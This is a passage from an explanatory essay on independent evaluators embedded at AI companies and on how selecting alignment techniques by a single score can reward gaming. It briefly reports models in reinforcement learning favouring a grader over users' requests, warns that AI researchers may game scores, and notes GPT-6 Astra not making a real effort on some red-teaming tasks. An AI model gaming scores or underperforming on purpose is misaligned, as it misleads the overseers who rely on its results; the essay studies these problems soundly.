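On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had access similar to an employee's. The company says evaluators should hold no shares in it. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six evaluators publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

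METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the assessors' main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the cuts and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust but can't check the reasoning. Companies don't always remove evidence this important. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, the assessors said that, apart from exceptions they noted, nothing else the companies had removed was important to their conclusions.

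OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers.
- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed.
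- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what it learns.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam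 Altman, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like ordinary contract work.

Outside review can change a company's safety argument. After METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, it issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. But giving assessors access doesn't guarantee that their work will have an effect. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), assessors warn that their work "may not amount to much" if they lack resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

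Assessors could make demonstrations less influential by giving regulators more evidence than what a company chooses to show. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the check most relevant to how companies choose techniques. If it shows that OpenAI's tests miss deception, there will be less reason to trust any technique OpenAI chose using those tests, but OpenAI can correct them before choosing the next one.

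All of these arrangements are voluntary. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Compulsory audits mainly affect the safety tax, because no large developer can save money or avoid embarrassment by skipping them. How much the audits improve the choice of techniques will depend on whether auditors test what safeguards do or only confirm that a company has followed its procedures.

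### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already speed up AI research, and they could also propose and test far more alignment techniques than people can. METR's October assessment covers AI research at Anthropic as a whole, not alignment research in particular, and both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. If a single score decides which of these techniques are kept, having many more candidates can make the choice worse.

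Suppose a technique's score is its true effect plus noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, as in the earlier example of a noisy signal. Effects are measured in standard deviations from the average. One candidate in 1,000 gets an enormous score even though its effect is no better than average, and the adopter picks the candidate with the highest score.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner has gamed the score | Average true effect of the winner | Average true effect if a second test exposes 99% of gaming |
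|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 | 2.46 |

More candidates help at first, because the best of 100 honest techniques is usually better than the best of ten. As the number grows further, the adopter becomes increasingly likely to pick a candidate that has gamed the score. A second test postpones this problem but doesn't remove it, since with 100,000 candidates the figure in the last column would fall back to about 1.1. The second test also has to fail in different ways from the first, because two AI judges that both favour confident prose would be little better than one.

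The one-in-1,000 share is invented, but both people and models do learn to exploit scores. Anthropic paid the testers of its first classifiers according to an automatic grade. The most successful testers mainly exploited the grading, partly by getting very long answers, and Sharma and colleagues judged many of those answers much less useful than their grades implied. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which, over the course of reinforcement learning, models increasingly favoured what a grader preferred over what users had asked for. An AI trained this way might, when doing research, game scores much more often than a human researcher would.

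Automation could also make careful testing easier. AI systems might be able to repeat every study several times, which Smaldino and McElreath thought implausible for human scientists, and to attack each new technique in ways its inventor hadn't considered. That would help only if the systems made a real effort, which GPT-6 Astra did not do on some of its red-teaming tasks.
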